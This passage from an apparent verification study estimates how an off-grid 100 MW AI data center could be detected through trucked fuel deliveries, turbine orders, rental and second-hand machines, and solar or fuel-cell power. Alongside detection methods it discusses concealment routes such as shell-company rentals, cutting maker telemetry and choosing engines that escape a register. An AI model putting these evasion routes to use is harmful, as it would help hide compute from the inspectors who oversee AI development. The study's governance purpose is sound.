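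An outside observer would then have to look for the pipe. To bury a large pipeline, builders usually clear a strip 75 to 100 feet wide, or two to three pixels in Sentinel-2's free images. In a desert like the one around Santa Teresa, the scar can stay visible for years. Searching a whole country for one narrow line would be difficult, but an analyst who already suspected a building could look for a scar between it and the nearest gas transmission line. If there was no scar and the site had no gas wells of its own, its fuel would have to arrive by road or rail.

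## Fuel by truck and rail: supplying a site with no pipeline

Gas companies already truck fuel to towns that pipelines don't reach, including Fairbanks in Alaska and Whitehorse in Yukon. A data center supplied this way would have no delivery point of its own in a pipeline company's daily postings. But the 100 MW reference site would need a truckload of fuel about once an hour, all year.

### Working out the deliveries

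Liquefied natural gas (LNG) is natural gas cooled to about −260°F, which turns it into a liquid. One litre of LNG becomes about 620 litres of gas, according to North of 56's *LNG vs. Propane* (2013), so a US gallon becomes about 83 cubic feet and contains roughly 86,000 Btu. The reference site burns 24,000 million Btu a day, or 280,000 gallons of LNG. A witness at an Alaska Legislature hearing (2017) used a rounder conversion, which would give 255,000 gallons.

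The number of trucks depends on how heavy a load the roads allow. On most US highways, a tanker can carry about 10,000 gallons of LNG, so the site would need 28 a day. The trailers that supply Fairbanks used to hold up to 11,000 gallons, according to the Juneau Empire's *New trailer could boost size of Fairbanks LNG deliveries*, and now hold about 14,000, which would mean 20 a day. According to North of 56, a single truck in northern Canada can carry up to 100,000 litres, which would reduce the number to 11.

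Compressed gas is bulkier. A large modern trailer carries about 400,000 cubic feet in high-pressure cylinders, so the site would need 58 a day, or one every 25 minutes.

Diesel contains about 137,000 Btu a gallon, so the site would burn 175,000 gallons a day, or 23 tankers of 7,500 gallons each. An air permit for a Virginia data center supports this figure. The state's environmental regulator limited each 2,750 kW diesel generator to 53.48 pounds of NOx an hour and assumed 0.277 pounds of NOx per gallon burned (Virginia DEQ, 2023), which works out to 193 gallons an hour per generator. At that rate, generating 100 MW would take about 168,000 gallons a day, or one tanker fewer.

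| Fuel | Reference site, per day | Truckloads a day at 100 MW | Truckloads a day at 10 MW | Rail cars at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LNG | 280,000 gallons | 28 | 3 | 9 or 10 a day |
| Compressed gas | 23 million cubic feet | 58 | 6 | not normally moved this way |
| Diesel | 175,000 gallons | 23 | 2 or 3 | 6 a day |

Assuming 30,000 gallons per car, one train of about 40 cars a week could supply the site with diesel, but the site would need a long siding, which is easy to see from above. A 10 MW site would need only about four cars a week. LNG is harder to send by rail. In January 2025, a US appeals court struck down a federal rule that had allowed it in rail tank cars, leaving shippers to seek special approval.

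### Fairbanks and Whitehorse

Fairbanks uses trucked gas all year. Since October 2025, trucks have hauled LNG 500 miles south from a plant near Deadhorse, in Alaska's northern oil fields. Marshall reports in *Energy on the Move* that the local gas utility, which has more than 3,400 customers, receives three or four of these tankers a week. That much gas would generate only about 2.5 MW in the reference site's turbines. Producing 100 MW would take about 140 such tankers a week.

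An earlier contract covered more than a thousand truckloads from another plant, at Point MacKenzie, in its first year, according to KUAC's *IGU Board Awards Contract to Fairbanks Trucking Firm to Haul LNG*. At 11,000 gallons each, a thousand loads would fuel about 11 MW of generation for a year. A 10 MW data center would therefore need roughly as much trucked gas as that contract was to bring to a whole city.

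Alaska once planned a supply chain large enough for the reference site. In January 2013, a state agency told the Alaska Legislature (2013) that its trucking project assumed a plant producing 9 billion cubic feet of gas a year, slightly more than the site's 8.5 billion. Later that year, S&P Global (2013) reported that the project would need 60 to 70 trucks for the 500-mile run. This is consistent with the calculation here, since delivering 20 tankers a day requires 60 trucks if a round trip takes three days.

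Whitehorse burns LNG only when winter demand is high or its hydroelectric plants are out of service, according to the National Energy Board's *Provincial and Territorial Energy Profiles*. The local utility, Yukon Energy, stores about 500,000 litres of LNG, enough to run the reference site for 11 hours.

A site this size would be hard to hide in Yukon. The territory's record peak demand, in December 2025, was 127 MW, according to the Government of Yukon's *Yukon government and City of Whitehorse double mutual aid capacity* (2026). The reference site would also burn about 4,200 barrels of diesel a day, more than two and a half times Yukon's average daily use of all petroleum products in 2016. The same amount would be about 0.1% of US diesel use and would not show up in national statistics.

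### What the supply chain needs

An LNG-fueled site depends on a liquefaction plant, and few small plants can make enough. The Deadhorse plant can make 150,000 gallons a day, and the reference site would need almost twice that. If the plant takes its gas from an interstate pipeline, that gas still appears in the pipeline company's postings, but at the plant's delivery point instead of the data center's. Diesel is easier to obtain because any large fuel terminal can load it.

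The site needs unloading bays, insulated tanks and equipment to turn the LNG back into gas. A tanker takes about an hour to unload and another would arrive every 51 minutes, so the site needs at least two bays, and more if trucks tend to arrive together.

One LNG tanker carries 51 minutes of fuel for the site, so even a small reserve could cover a missed delivery. To keep running through a storm that closed the road for three days, the site would need 840,000 gallons of LNG, or 11 or 12 tanks of 75,000 gallons each. Three days of diesel would fit in a single steel tank about 15 meters wide and 11 meters high. Compressed gas is much less practical to store, since three days' supply would fill 174 parked trailers. Fairbanks has 5.5 million gallons of LNG storage to get through the winter, enough to run the reference site for about 20 days.

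The 500-mile Fairbanks route would also need more than 80 drivers if each worked five days a week. From a plant 100 miles away, about ten trucks running day and night could keep up. US drivers of these loads need a hazardous-materials endorsement, which involves a federal background check. Each truck must display a placard identifying its cargo, so anyone at the roadside who knows that 1972 is the number for LNG can recognize it. Shippers must keep the shipping papers for each load for two years. The reference site would use about a million pounds of LNG a day, and US sites that store more than 10,000 pounds of such fuels generally have to report them every year to emergency planners and the local fire department.

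Cost would not rule out trucking. S&P Global reported an expected price in Fairbanks of $15 to $17 per thousand cubic feet. At that price, fuel for the reference site would cost roughly $130 million to $140 million a year. This is several times the usual price of pipeline gas in the United States, but much less than the billions that 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost.

### A day on diesel in Virginia

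On July 16, 2026, a power failure put the gas turbines out of action at Vantage's off-grid data center in Sterling, Virginia, and it had to run on diesel for almost 24 hours. The data center is close to the reference site's size. It gets gas for its eight turbines from a pipeline and has 51 diesel generators, most of them for emergencies. The turbines began normal operation in April 2024, according to the state regulator, although Cleanview's *Vantage VA2* says construction at the site was not complete until September 2025.

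The turbines' normal running hours give a rough estimate of the diesel burned that day. Virginia DEQ's *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA)* (2026) gives about 47,800 combined turbine-hours for 2025, an average of 5.5 turbines running at a time. At full power, they would have generated 90 MW, but they may well have been running at part load, so a range of 45 to 90 MW is safer. Supplying that much power for 24 hours would have taken about 76,000 to 152,000 gallons of diesel, or 10 to 20 tankers. The generators' reported NOx emissions imply that they burned about 128,000 gallons in all of 2025.

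Tankers may not have come that day, because backup generators usually have their own tanks with enough fuel for a day or two. A site that always ran on diesel would need deliveries continually. The regulator also limits the Vantage generators to a combined 685,325 gallons a year, enough to supply 100 MW for about four days. For every delivery, Vantage must get a certificate from the supplier with the supplier's name, the date and the quantity. An inspector could use these certificates to work out how much fuel the site had received without counting trucks.

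The neighbors noticed the generators right away. Greg Pirio, who lives across the street, measured 60 decibels at his property line, above the county's nighttime limit of 55, and went to stay with his daughter because of the noise and fumes. Northern Virginia Magazine's *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution* reports that he complained to the state regulator, whose director replied that the agency had no authority to stop the generators in an emergency. In Inside Climate News's *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center's Polluting Generators*, Mike Turner, a county supervisor for another area, said that many emails came in when diesel generators there ran for four or five days.

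In June 2025, Microsoft ran 62 emergency engines for seven days at its data center in Leesburg, Virginia, after a substation failed. Virginia fined the company nearly $2.5 million because the engines exceeded their emission limits, according to CBS News' *Virginia fines a Microsoft data center for emissions violations* (2026). According to Virginia DEQ, a typical generator burns about 174 gallons an hour. If all 62 engines had run at that rate for the whole week, they would have burned 1.8 million gallons, or about 240 tanker loads. Microsoft reported the failure itself, so the case is weak evidence of whether anyone would have noticed the deliveries.

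Diesel would also make a site's exhaust easier to detect. At the hourly limit in the Vantage permit, 100 MW of diesel generators would emit about 880 kg of NOx an hour, around 20 times as much as the reference site's turbines with ordinary low-NOx burners. The diesel rate is more than twice the rate at which Huang and Wang found that the TROPOMI satellite instrument had an even chance of detecting a plume. The permit limit is a maximum, and catalysts could greatly reduce the emissions. Without them, an owner who switched from pipeline gas to diesel would avoid leaving evidence in the pipeline records but would produce a much more detectable plume.

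### Who could notice the deliveries

The fuel supplier is the most likely to notice the site. The reference site would be the largest customer of almost any small liquefaction plant, and the plant's operator would know where the trucks were going. With the government's cooperation, an inspector could start with a list of such plants and ask each operator for its biggest customers. This would work less well for diesel, because many more terminals sell it and each may load hundreds of trucks a day.

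Tax records could help detect a site that runs on diesel. US terminal operators report to the IRS each month how much fuel leaves their terminals and which state it is going to. An unexplained rise of 64 million gallons a year, the reference site's full demand, might be noticeable in a small state but not in Texas. The reports are confidential and don't give the final user's address, so they could narrow a search but couldn't locate the site on their own.

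Toll cameras and weighbridges record individual trucks, so on roads that have both, they could show the same tankers traveling one way full and returning empty. The reference site's LNG deliveries would add 56 tanker trips a day to the nearest road, counting both directions. That would be a tiny increase on a busy freight route, but it could be most of the heavy traffic on a quiet rural road.

Satellite images are a poor way to count deliveries. If each LNG tanker spends an hour at the site, an image will show one or two on average, and about three in ten images will show none. At a 10 MW site, almost nine in ten would show none. A tanker is also too small to recognize in Sentinel-2's free images, since even the large trailer in Petroleum News' *LNG trailer for Fairbanks undergoing trials* is only 75 feet long. The storage tanks and unloading bays are better targets because they appear in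 every image.

Local residents could also notice the trucks, but the Virginia complaints were about generators, which make noise however their fuel arrives. Drivers would know more than residents because they see the cargo, the destination and how often deliveries are made.

### When the traffic stops looking ordinary

A 10 MW site could look like an ordinary fuel user in most industrial areas. It would need two or three diesel tankers a day, about as many as a busy truck stop receives. Three LNG tankers a day would be more unusual, as the Fairbanks contract shows, but a factory without a pipeline might need as many.

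At around 50 MW, the fuel deliveries become hard to explain. A site that size would receive 14 LNG tankers or about a dozen diesel tankers every day. Few businesses other than large mines and remote power stations burn that much trucked fuel, so an ordinary-looking building that received it but neither sold fuel nor shipped a product would be very suspicious. The number of trucks alone would not stand out, because large warehouses and quarries handle many more. In a remote area, though, even a 10 MW site could attract attention.

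These thresholds are rough judgments from a few comparisons. They would be firmer if researchers had tried to pick out a trucked power plant from real traffic and fuel records without knowing its location. The delivery counts are much more certain because they follow from the energy in the fuel and the size of the trucks. More efficient generators would help the owner only a little, since even at 60 percent efficiency a 100 MW plant would need about 16 LNG tankers a day.

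## Turbine orders, rental fleets and second-hand machines

The owner of a hidden site can choose how its fuel arrives but still has to get generators from someone, so an inspector could start with the companies that make and sell them. This is fairly easy for the largest gas turbines. But most data centers that generate their own power use smaller machines, many of which come from rental fleets, previous owners or old aircraft.

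### Why large turbines are easy to track

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries took 90 percent of the world's orders for heavy-duty gas turbines over the last decade, according to the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, cited in pv magazine's *Can solar and energy storage plug the gas leak?* (2026). The current shortage is letting other manufacturers into the market. Italy's Ansaldo Energia, for example, is selling turbines in the United States again (Patel, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, 2026).

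There are also few buyers. GE Vernova has about 100 customers for gas-fired equipment in 25 countries, and a fifth of them run data centers, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*.

Those customers wait years for turbines. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center, announced a report on the shortage on October 30, 2026. The report put worldwide orders at about 103 GW in 2025, up 72 percent in a year, and the wait for some large turbines at more than five years, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. Turbine makers helped organize the workshop that produced these numbers, but outside figures from Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, are close to them. He counted 846 turbines ordered worldwide in 2025, totaling 100.3 GW, and puts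 the wait at more than five years for large turbines and 18 to 36 months for smaller ones.

| Maker | Gas turbines on order | Wait for a new customer |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW in July 2026, including reservations | Delivery between 2030 and 2032 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW in August 2026, orders only | About three years |
| Mitsubishi | 32 or 35 GW in August 2026 | not given |

GE Vernova reported a total of 83 GW at the end of 2025. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company was already taking reservations for 2031 when its total reached 116 GW. In October the company expected to finish the year with at least 130 GW, according to *GE Vernova rivede al rialzo guidance 2026 dopo solito terzo trimestre* (Teleborsa, 2026). The other makers' figures come from *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand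 soars* (Jaffe, 2026), which gives two different totals for Mitsubishi. Siemens Energy's figure excludes reservations. The company expected 90 to 100 GW including reservations by the end of September, according to S&P Global.

Published waiting times for new turbines range from two to eight years, partly because they cover different makers and sizes. If the wait is three to five years, the maker of a new large turbine that starts up in 2030 will have recorded the order between 2025 and 2027.

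SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, has ordered equipment from GE Vernova for just under 8 GW at one site in Ohio. GE Vernova had collected more than half the contract's value by December 2026, although shipments will not pick up until 2028 and 2029, according to Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards*. SoftBank also recorded a $3.7 billion charge in its accounts after revising its equipment plans for Ohio and other projects. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* names Kiewit as the construction contractor. An outsider can therefore learn the buyer, the state, the rough size and the builder two years before most of the machines ship.

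Delivery is also hard to hide. A large turbine weighs several hundred tonnes and travels by ship, by special rail car or, with road permits, on a slow trailer with dozens of wheels. The manufacturer's engineers usually help install it.

A 100 MW site would have little use for such a machine. A data center that relies on a single 400 MW turbine loses power whenever the turbine stops. Only one of the 59 behind-the-meter projects in Thomas's survey planned to use heavy-duty turbines. Data centers mostly compete with utilities for turbines of 30 to 100 MW, according to POWER Magazine's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix in 2030*.

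### Deals outside the queue

xAI found the quickest way around the queue. It began bringing in mobile gas generators from VoltaGrid, a company that supplies power equipment to sites without a grid connection, in June 2024. It later added dozens of TM2500s, 35 MW turbines on trailers that GE Vernova says it can install in 14 days. The public learned about most of xAI's machines from images and state records, and Thomas identified the TM2500s from satellite photographs.

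Some of the later purchases became known because SpaceX, xAI's parent, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US law required it to publish a prospectus describing its major commitments. On April 30, 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy about $2 billion of mobile gas turbines and related equipment, according to Gizmodo. In March it had ordered $805 million of turbines for delivery through 2029, according to traeai, which appears to have reposted a WIRED article. The prospectus did not name the seller in either deal.

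The $2 billion price gives only a rough idea of how many turbines SpaceX bought. It would buy 1,900 MW at about $1,030 a kilowatt, the price in Crusoe's order described below, or 670 MW at $3,000 a kilowatt, Noble's average for early 2026. That is between 19 and 55 trailers of 35 MW each. A private company with no plans to sell shares would not have had to publish even the price.

Crusoe, which developed OpenAI's campus in Abilene, first ordered 29 aircraft-derived turbines from GE Vernova. In December 2025 it ordered another 29, for $1.25 billion, from Boom Supersonic, which is developing an airliner and had never sold a power generator. The Boom turbines produce 42 MW each, or about 1.21 GW in total. As a startup with its first turbine customer, Boom had good reason to publicize the order. It announced the deal itself when it introduced the turbine, along with $300 million in new funding,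 according to Data Center Frontier's *Aeroderivative Turbines Move to the Center of AI Data Center Power Strategy* (2026).

In February 2026, a second supplier in the same deal, Baker Hughes, announced that it would supply 25 electrical generators for Boom's turbines, in addition to earlier orders. Someone who didn't know about the turbine order could have found the project through the generator order.

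Meta's 366 MW plant in El Paso, by contrast, will use 813 small generators of 450 kW each. It will run entirely off the grid for its first five years. Meta arranged the contract with the builder, Enchanted Rock of Houston, through the local utility, El Paso Electric, so the utility knows about the plant even though it won't be connected to the grid at first. Thomas doesn't say which document gave the number of generators, but thinks they are almost certainly a model that Generac builds for Enchanted Rock.

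ProEnergy buys engines that once powered Boeing 747s and rebuilds them as 50 MW turbines. Jacobs reports in *AI data centers are turning to jet engines and diesel* that the company has sold more than 1 GW of these turbines, at least 20 machines, and now makes more of the parts from scratch. Cleanview found 13 of them in the permits for the Goodnight campus in Texas, which Crusoe is developing for Google.

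Conversions also confuse the record of who made a machine. Thomas describes the Goodnight plant in one place as 13 ProEnergy turbines and seven from another company, and elsewhere as 20 LM6000s, a GE model built around the same aircraft engine as ProEnergy's turbines. An inspector who asked GE Vernova for a list of its LM6000 customers might therefore not learn about the 13 ProEnergy turbines.

Ordinary industrial turbines are also resold. Fermi America bought three used GE turbines from an industrial plant in New Jersey, with a combined output of 135 MW, more than the reference site needs. It also bought six Siemens turbines, still in their crates, that a liquefied gas company had ordered for a different project. Fermi sells shares to the public, so it had good reason to advertise turbines it already owned.

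An order can change hands before it is filled. In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion to take over orders that OnePwr, a Texas company, had placed two years earlier for construction services and Caterpillar generators with a capacity of up to 1.7 GW, according to The National Law Review's *The Juice Is Worth the (Mechanical) Squeeze*. An inspector who checked Caterpillar's orders that summer would have found OnePwr's name instead of an AI company's, and Anthropic's role became known through the press.

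### How few machines the reference site needs

Data centers typically install one or two more generators than they need, so that one can stop for repairs. The table includes two spares for turbines and one spare for every ten piston engines, which are smaller and need service more often.

| Machine | Output of each | Needed for 100 MW | With spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| TM2500 trailer turbine | 35 MW | 3 | 5 |
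| SMT-130 trailer turbine | 16.5 MW | 7 | 9 |
| Boom turbine | 42 MW | 3 | 5 |
| ProEnergy converted aircraft engine | 50 MW | 2 | 4 |
| Jenbacher piston engine | 4.5 MW | 23 | 26 |
| Caterpillar piston engine | about 2 MW | 50 | 55 |
| Enchanted Rock generator | 0.45 MW | 223 | 246 |

The reference site would need five TM2500s, less than 1.5 percent of the more than 350 that GE Vernova has shipped worldwide. Utilities and other owners keep many of those machines, and nobody publishes how many are for rent. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed company that has supplied turbines to xAI, told investors in 2025 that it expected its fleet to reach about 1,700 MW by 2027. Five TM2500s would be about a tenth of that capacity.

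More trailer turbines will soon be available, because xAI has agreed to remove 69 from Southaven by 2027. If they average 18 MW each, like the first 27, they could power eight reference sites with spares. An inspector who recorded their serial numbers before they left could try to track each one to its next site.

Piston engines are much harder to count. VoltaGrid's plant for OpenAI in Shackelford County will have 620 of them, so an order for 26 more would attract little notice at the factory. Meta's El Paso plant alone will have nearly as many generators as all the gas turbines that customers ordered worldwide in 2025.

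### What an inspector could still follow

**Rental contracts.** A rental company has to know where its turbines are, because it insures them and needs to get them back. If it is listed on a stock exchange, it also reports its revenue and usually its fleet's capacity. US accounting rules require it to disclose when a single customer brings in at least 10 percent of revenue, but it doesn't have to name the customer. At a company the size of Solaris, renting turbines to the reference site would bring in close to 10 percent of revenue. An inspector could learn from these accounts that someone had rented 175 MW, but would need the contract to learn where the turbines went.

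Every turbine has a serial number, and so do its most important parts. An inspector who finds a turbine can ask the maker who first bought it, then trace the later owners. Serial numbers are much less useful for finding a turbine in the first place. Tracing is also harder for aircraft engines converted to generate power, because the aviation rules that require airlines to track the life of critical parts stop applying once an engine will no longer fly.

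Pete Cannata, an executive at the hosting company Atlantic.Net, told Data Center Frontier that turbines need inspections every 8,000 to 10,000 running hours and regular maintenance every 25,000. The reference site's three turbines would run a combined 26,280 hours a year, so once they were no longer new, the site would need about three inspections and one round of the 25,000-hour maintenance each year.

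If the data center started with five new turbines and split the work equally among them, the first inspection would be due after about a year and a half and the larger service after almost five years. The owner could finish many large training runs before an outside mechanic needed to visit. Piston engines need maintenance far more often, but an owner can hire mechanics to do it on site.

**Spare parts.** The blades in a turbine's hottest section wear out, and few companies can make them. According to POWER Magazine, deliveries are so late that owners are increasingly repairing and reusing old parts. The shortage makes new blades easier to trace, because suppliers keep waiting lists, but it also sends more work to repair shops. An owner who planned ahead could buy a spare turbine and take parts from it.

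**Remote monitoring.** Makers often monitor their machines remotely to predict faults, and Boom is building this into its turbine. If the reference site's turbines were connected, their makers would see them running at the same high output day and night. An owner hiding a data center would cut the connection, but the maker would then have a list of machines that had stopped sending data. That list would also include second-hand machines whose owners have no service contract.

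**Customs and export records.** International customs codes have a separate category for gas turbines above 5 MW. But a turbine already attached to its generator usually falls under a broader code for generating sets, and a used aircraft engine may enter as an aircraft engine. Published statistics give totals for each country, so they might reveal unusual imports by a small country but not five turbines bound for a large one. Export licenses are less helpful because ordinary industrial turbines generally need one only for destinations under sanctions, such as Russia and Iran.

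Four Siemens turbines reached Crimea despite sanctions. Siemens had sold them for a power station at Taman, in southern Russia, under a contract that barred their use in Crimea. In 2017 journalists reported that turbines had arrived there, and Siemens then confirmed that all four had. Although Siemens knew the buyer and the intended site, and each turbine was several times too heavy for an ordinary truck, the move was discovered only through a sighting.

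### Whether resale defeats order tracking

A search of public information would probably miss the machines for a 100 MW site. Five trailer turbines are too small an order for a maker to announce, and the owner could rent them through a shell company or buy them from an abandoned project. Even among lawful projects, whose developers often advertise their suppliers, Thomas at first found no equipment deal for about a third.

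The case for tracking is stronger if inspectors have a legal right to see companies' records. Five manufacturers account for 94 percent of the on-site capacity for which Thomas had identified the equipment by June 2026. Their share of the whole market is probably lower, because he identified the equipment for less than a third of the planned capacity. Still, aircraft-derived turbines come from a few designs, and only specialized shops can overhaul them. An agreement could require makers, rental companies and repair shops to report the serial number and location of every turbine they sell, rent or service. If orders continued at the 2025 rate, new turbines would add fewer than a thousand entries a year to this register.

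Such a register would start with big gaps because it would miss turbines already in use. Many of those date from around 2000 and are now due for major overhauls, so repair shops could fill some of the gaps within a few years. An owner who bought machines before the register began and had them repaired privately might stay off it. There is also a large reserve of old military engines. US officials estimate that those stored at an air force base in Arizona could generate up to 40 GW, although their condition is unclear and the military controls them.

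Piston engines would be the better choice for an owner trying to escape a register. They are common in hospitals, mines and ordinary data centers. The engine maker Cummins has sold more than 39 GW of generators to data centers alone, mostly for backup. The wait is also shorter, at one to three years, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*. But the methane these engines release would make the site easier to detect by satellite.

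Renting turbines or buying them second-hand hides a 100 MW plant well from outsiders, but less well from inspectors who can demand records. The records are more useful for a gigawatt site, which would need around 30 TM2500 turbines even without spares. That is nearly a tenth of all the TM2500s GE Vernova has shipped, and too many for the company and its larger customers to overlook.

### Countries that build their own turbines

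These methods depend on companies sharing their records or on turbines crossing a border. Neither is likely if a government hides a site in a country that makes its own turbines. China's Dongfang Electric put a 50 MW turbine of its own design into commercial service in 2023, and two of them would power the reference site. Russia has developed a 110 MW model. The government could order turbines from a state-owned factory and have the factory service them, leaving no export record, customs entry or published order.

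The United States has an even larger industry, including GE Vernova, Caterpillar and ProEnergy. Most of the deals described here are known because American companies advertised them or had to disclose them to investors and regulators. A secret government project could avoid those disclosures, and a foreign inspector would then depend on records that the US government could withhold.

Foreign governments would still have some evidence from the factories. Intelligence agencies can watch large machines leave a turbine plant, and a country that imports blades or rotor forgings leaves records with its suppliers. But these plants regularly ship turbines to ordinary power stations, so a few more shipments would reveal little unless someone tracked them to their destinations. Piston engines provide even weaker evidence because companies in many countries build them, including Wärtsilä in Finland,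 Bergen Engines in Norway and Hyundai in South Korea.

Countries with no turbine industry are easier to check because they have to import the machines, and the exporting countries keep their own records. Even if the importing government published nothing, an inspector could add up what other countries shipped there and compare the total with the importing country's known power stations. Resale through a third country or turbines already in the importing country would make the comparison less reliable.

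## Solar, fuel cells and reactors: power without combustion

A state-owned factory could supply turbines without a public record of the orders, but the turbines would still burn gas, heat their stacks and emit carbon dioxide. Solar panels, fuel cells and nuclear reactors can produce the same 100 MW without combustion. They avoid some of the traces a gas plant leaves, but each needs equipment that a gas plant doesn't.

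The table compares them with the reference site's simple-cycle turbines, on the assumption that fuel cells convert half of the gas's energy into electricity and a reactor plant converts 30 percent of its heat.

| 100 MW from | Gas a day | CO2 an hour | NOx an hour | Heat at the generators | New traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle turbines | 23 million cubic feet | 53 tonnes | 3 to 42 kg | 193 MW | |
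| Solar and batteries, no backup | none | none | none | little | 7 to 15 square km of panels, hundreds of battery containers |
| Fuel cells | 16 million cubic feet | 36 tonnes | 0.2 kg | 100 MW | Rows of fuel-cell modules, supercapacitors |
| Reactor | none | none | none | 230 MW | Nuclear fuel, cooling water, guards |

### Solar panels and batteries

In a sunny region, solar panels produce about 25 percent of their maximum output on average, a share that engineers call the capacity factor. Supplying a constant 100 MW therefore takes at least 400 MW of panels, which produce 2,400 MWh on an average day.

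Most of that electricity has to pass through batteries. According to Reinhardt (2025), in *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, many locations have about 18 hours a day without sun, so the batteries would have to supply 1,800 of the 2,400 MWh. If they return 90 percent of the energy that goes in, the panels have to produce 2,600 MWh a day, which requires about 430 MW of solar capacity.

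Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) allow 4.17 acres of land per megawatt of solar panels in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, a study of off-grid designs across the continental United States. At that density, 430 MW of panels would cover 7.3 square kilometers. A real array has to be larger to make up for cloudy weather. Reinhardt describes a 500 MW data center design that gets 90 percent of its power from the sun and 10 percent from gas. Its panels cover 19.7 square miles, or about 10 square kilometers per 100 MW of data center capacity.

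The site would need 1,800 MWh of storage to get through one night, or 360 of the 5 MWh battery containers that Newkirk and colleagues modeled. If clouds cut the panels' output to 40 percent of normal for five days, the array would fall about 1,360 MWh short each day, and covering the five-day shortfall would take another 1,360 containers. Doubling the panels to 860 MW would reduce the number of extra containers to 320, but the array would then cover nearly 15 square kilometers.

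This is why Newkirk and colleagues found that a site's cost depends much more on its worst five days of sun than on its total sunlight over the year. Power cost $0.21 a kilowatt-hour at a dry site in Colorado and $0.61 at a foggy one in northern California, though the two get about the same sunlight over the year. Their designs meet the full load 99 percent of the time. An owner willing to pause training in bad weather could build less, but the array could not shrink much below 7 square kilometers, because the computers would still need nearly as much energy over the year.

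Backup generators cover cloudy weather more cheaply, but they leave the traces of combustion that solar power avoids. Covering the five-day spell with diesel would take about 13 tanker loads a day, although the owner could store the fuel in advance. The cheapest mixes of solar and generator power may burn far more fuel than that. A 2024 white paper by three companies found that systems with 44 percent solar power were economically viable for training AI models, according to pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024). The other 56 percent would come from gas, so the site would use more than half of the reference site's fuel. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* proposes storing energy between seasons as hydrogen in salt caverns, which would limit the site to places with suitable rock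 and add a hydrogen plant.

Cost alone would not stop a determined owner. In *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*, Vernon estimated a cost of about $7,000 per kilowatt, after a US tax credit, for a site in Yuma, Arizona. At that rate, 100 MW would cost about $700 million, much less than the chips.

The closest working example is in Sparks, Nevada, where Crusoe runs AI chips on solar power and second-hand electric-car batteries. The system can deliver 12 MW and store 63 MWh. Crusoe (2026) reported that it was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months, with the grid as backup. But the load was light. The site had 2,000 chips, according to Energy Connects' *Crusoe, Redwood Partner on Data Center Powered by Used Batteries* (2025). They would draw about 2 MW by Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio, so full batteries could run them for more than a day. Crusoe is expanding the site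 to 20 MW on the same energy system, and at that load full batteries would last about three hours. The Sparks site shows that the equipment works, but it is little evidence that a large site could do without the grid.

### Working out what an array powers

An off-grid solar site without backup generators has no gas connection, no exhaust, and no engines that need an air permit. But the array would be hard to miss. An array of ten square kilometers would cover over 20 times the area of xAI's Southaven property and fill 100,000 pixels in Sentinel-2's free images. Newkirk and colleagues assume that construction takes 24 months, so a searcher would have two years of images to find it in.

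Solar farms are common, so the difficulty is telling which ones power a data center. An ordinary solar farm sends its electricity away through a substation and a transmission line, so a large array with neither must be powering something nearby. Newkirk and colleagues' conventional design distributes power around the site at 34,500 volts. At that voltage, delivering 100 MW takes about 1,700 amperes, which requires several heavy cables side by side, so the computers are probably within a few kilometers. The computers still give off 100 MW of heat and need the same chillers as at any other site.

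The batteries also help identify what the site powers. Hundreds of battery containers suggest a customer that also runs at night, whereas a hydrogen plant can run mainly when the sun shines. That customer could be a mine or a factory, so a searcher would still have to look for computer halls and their cooling equipment. But few lawful sites would look similar. In August 2025, Reinhardt, whose company develops software for these systems, knew of no data center that ran this way.

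If the owner connected the solar array to the grid, it would no longer stand out for lacking a transmission line. But the grid operator would then have a record of the array, and could notice that it delivered much less electricity than it should for its size.

### Fuel cells

A solid-oxide fuel cell, the type Bloom Energy makes, has a thin ceramic layer with air on one side and fuel on the other. At roughly 700 to 800°C, oxygen from the air picks up electrons and passes through the ceramic as ions. On the other side, the ions react with hydrogen and carbon monoxide, which the system makes from natural gas and steam. The reaction releases the electrons, which flow through an outside circuit as electric current.

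Nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into NOx in the heat of a flame. A fuel cell has no flame and is too cool for much NOx to form. When the developers of Project Jupiter switched from turbines to fuel cells, they lowered their target for the 2.45 GW plant to about 37 US tons of NOx a year, according to Holbrook and colleagues. That is less than 0.2 kg an hour per 100 MW, hundreds of times below the lowest satellite detection limits for a known site.

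Fuel cells still release the carbon in the gas as carbon dioxide. At 50 percent efficiency, the site would emit 36 tonnes an hour, about a third less than the reference site. That is near the low end of the likely range for the Tanager-1 satellite's practical detection limit, so the satellite might detect the plume in good conditions. The site would also take about 16,400 dekatherms of gas a day, in the same steady pattern as a turbine plant, so pipeline records would be almost as useful for detecting it.

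The generators' waste heat falls by almost half and comes from many small modules. If each module produces about 300 kW, the site needs more than 330 of them. Thermal images would show less contrast than over a turbine stack, but the rows of modules would be obvious in a sharp photograph.

Permits for fuel cells are simpler, but still required. Holbrook and colleagues report that Texas approved a 560 MW fuel-cell plant in under four weeks for a $900 fee. In Ohio, a 73 MW installation at an Amazon site needed both an air permit and approval for its location, and the city appealed the air permit.

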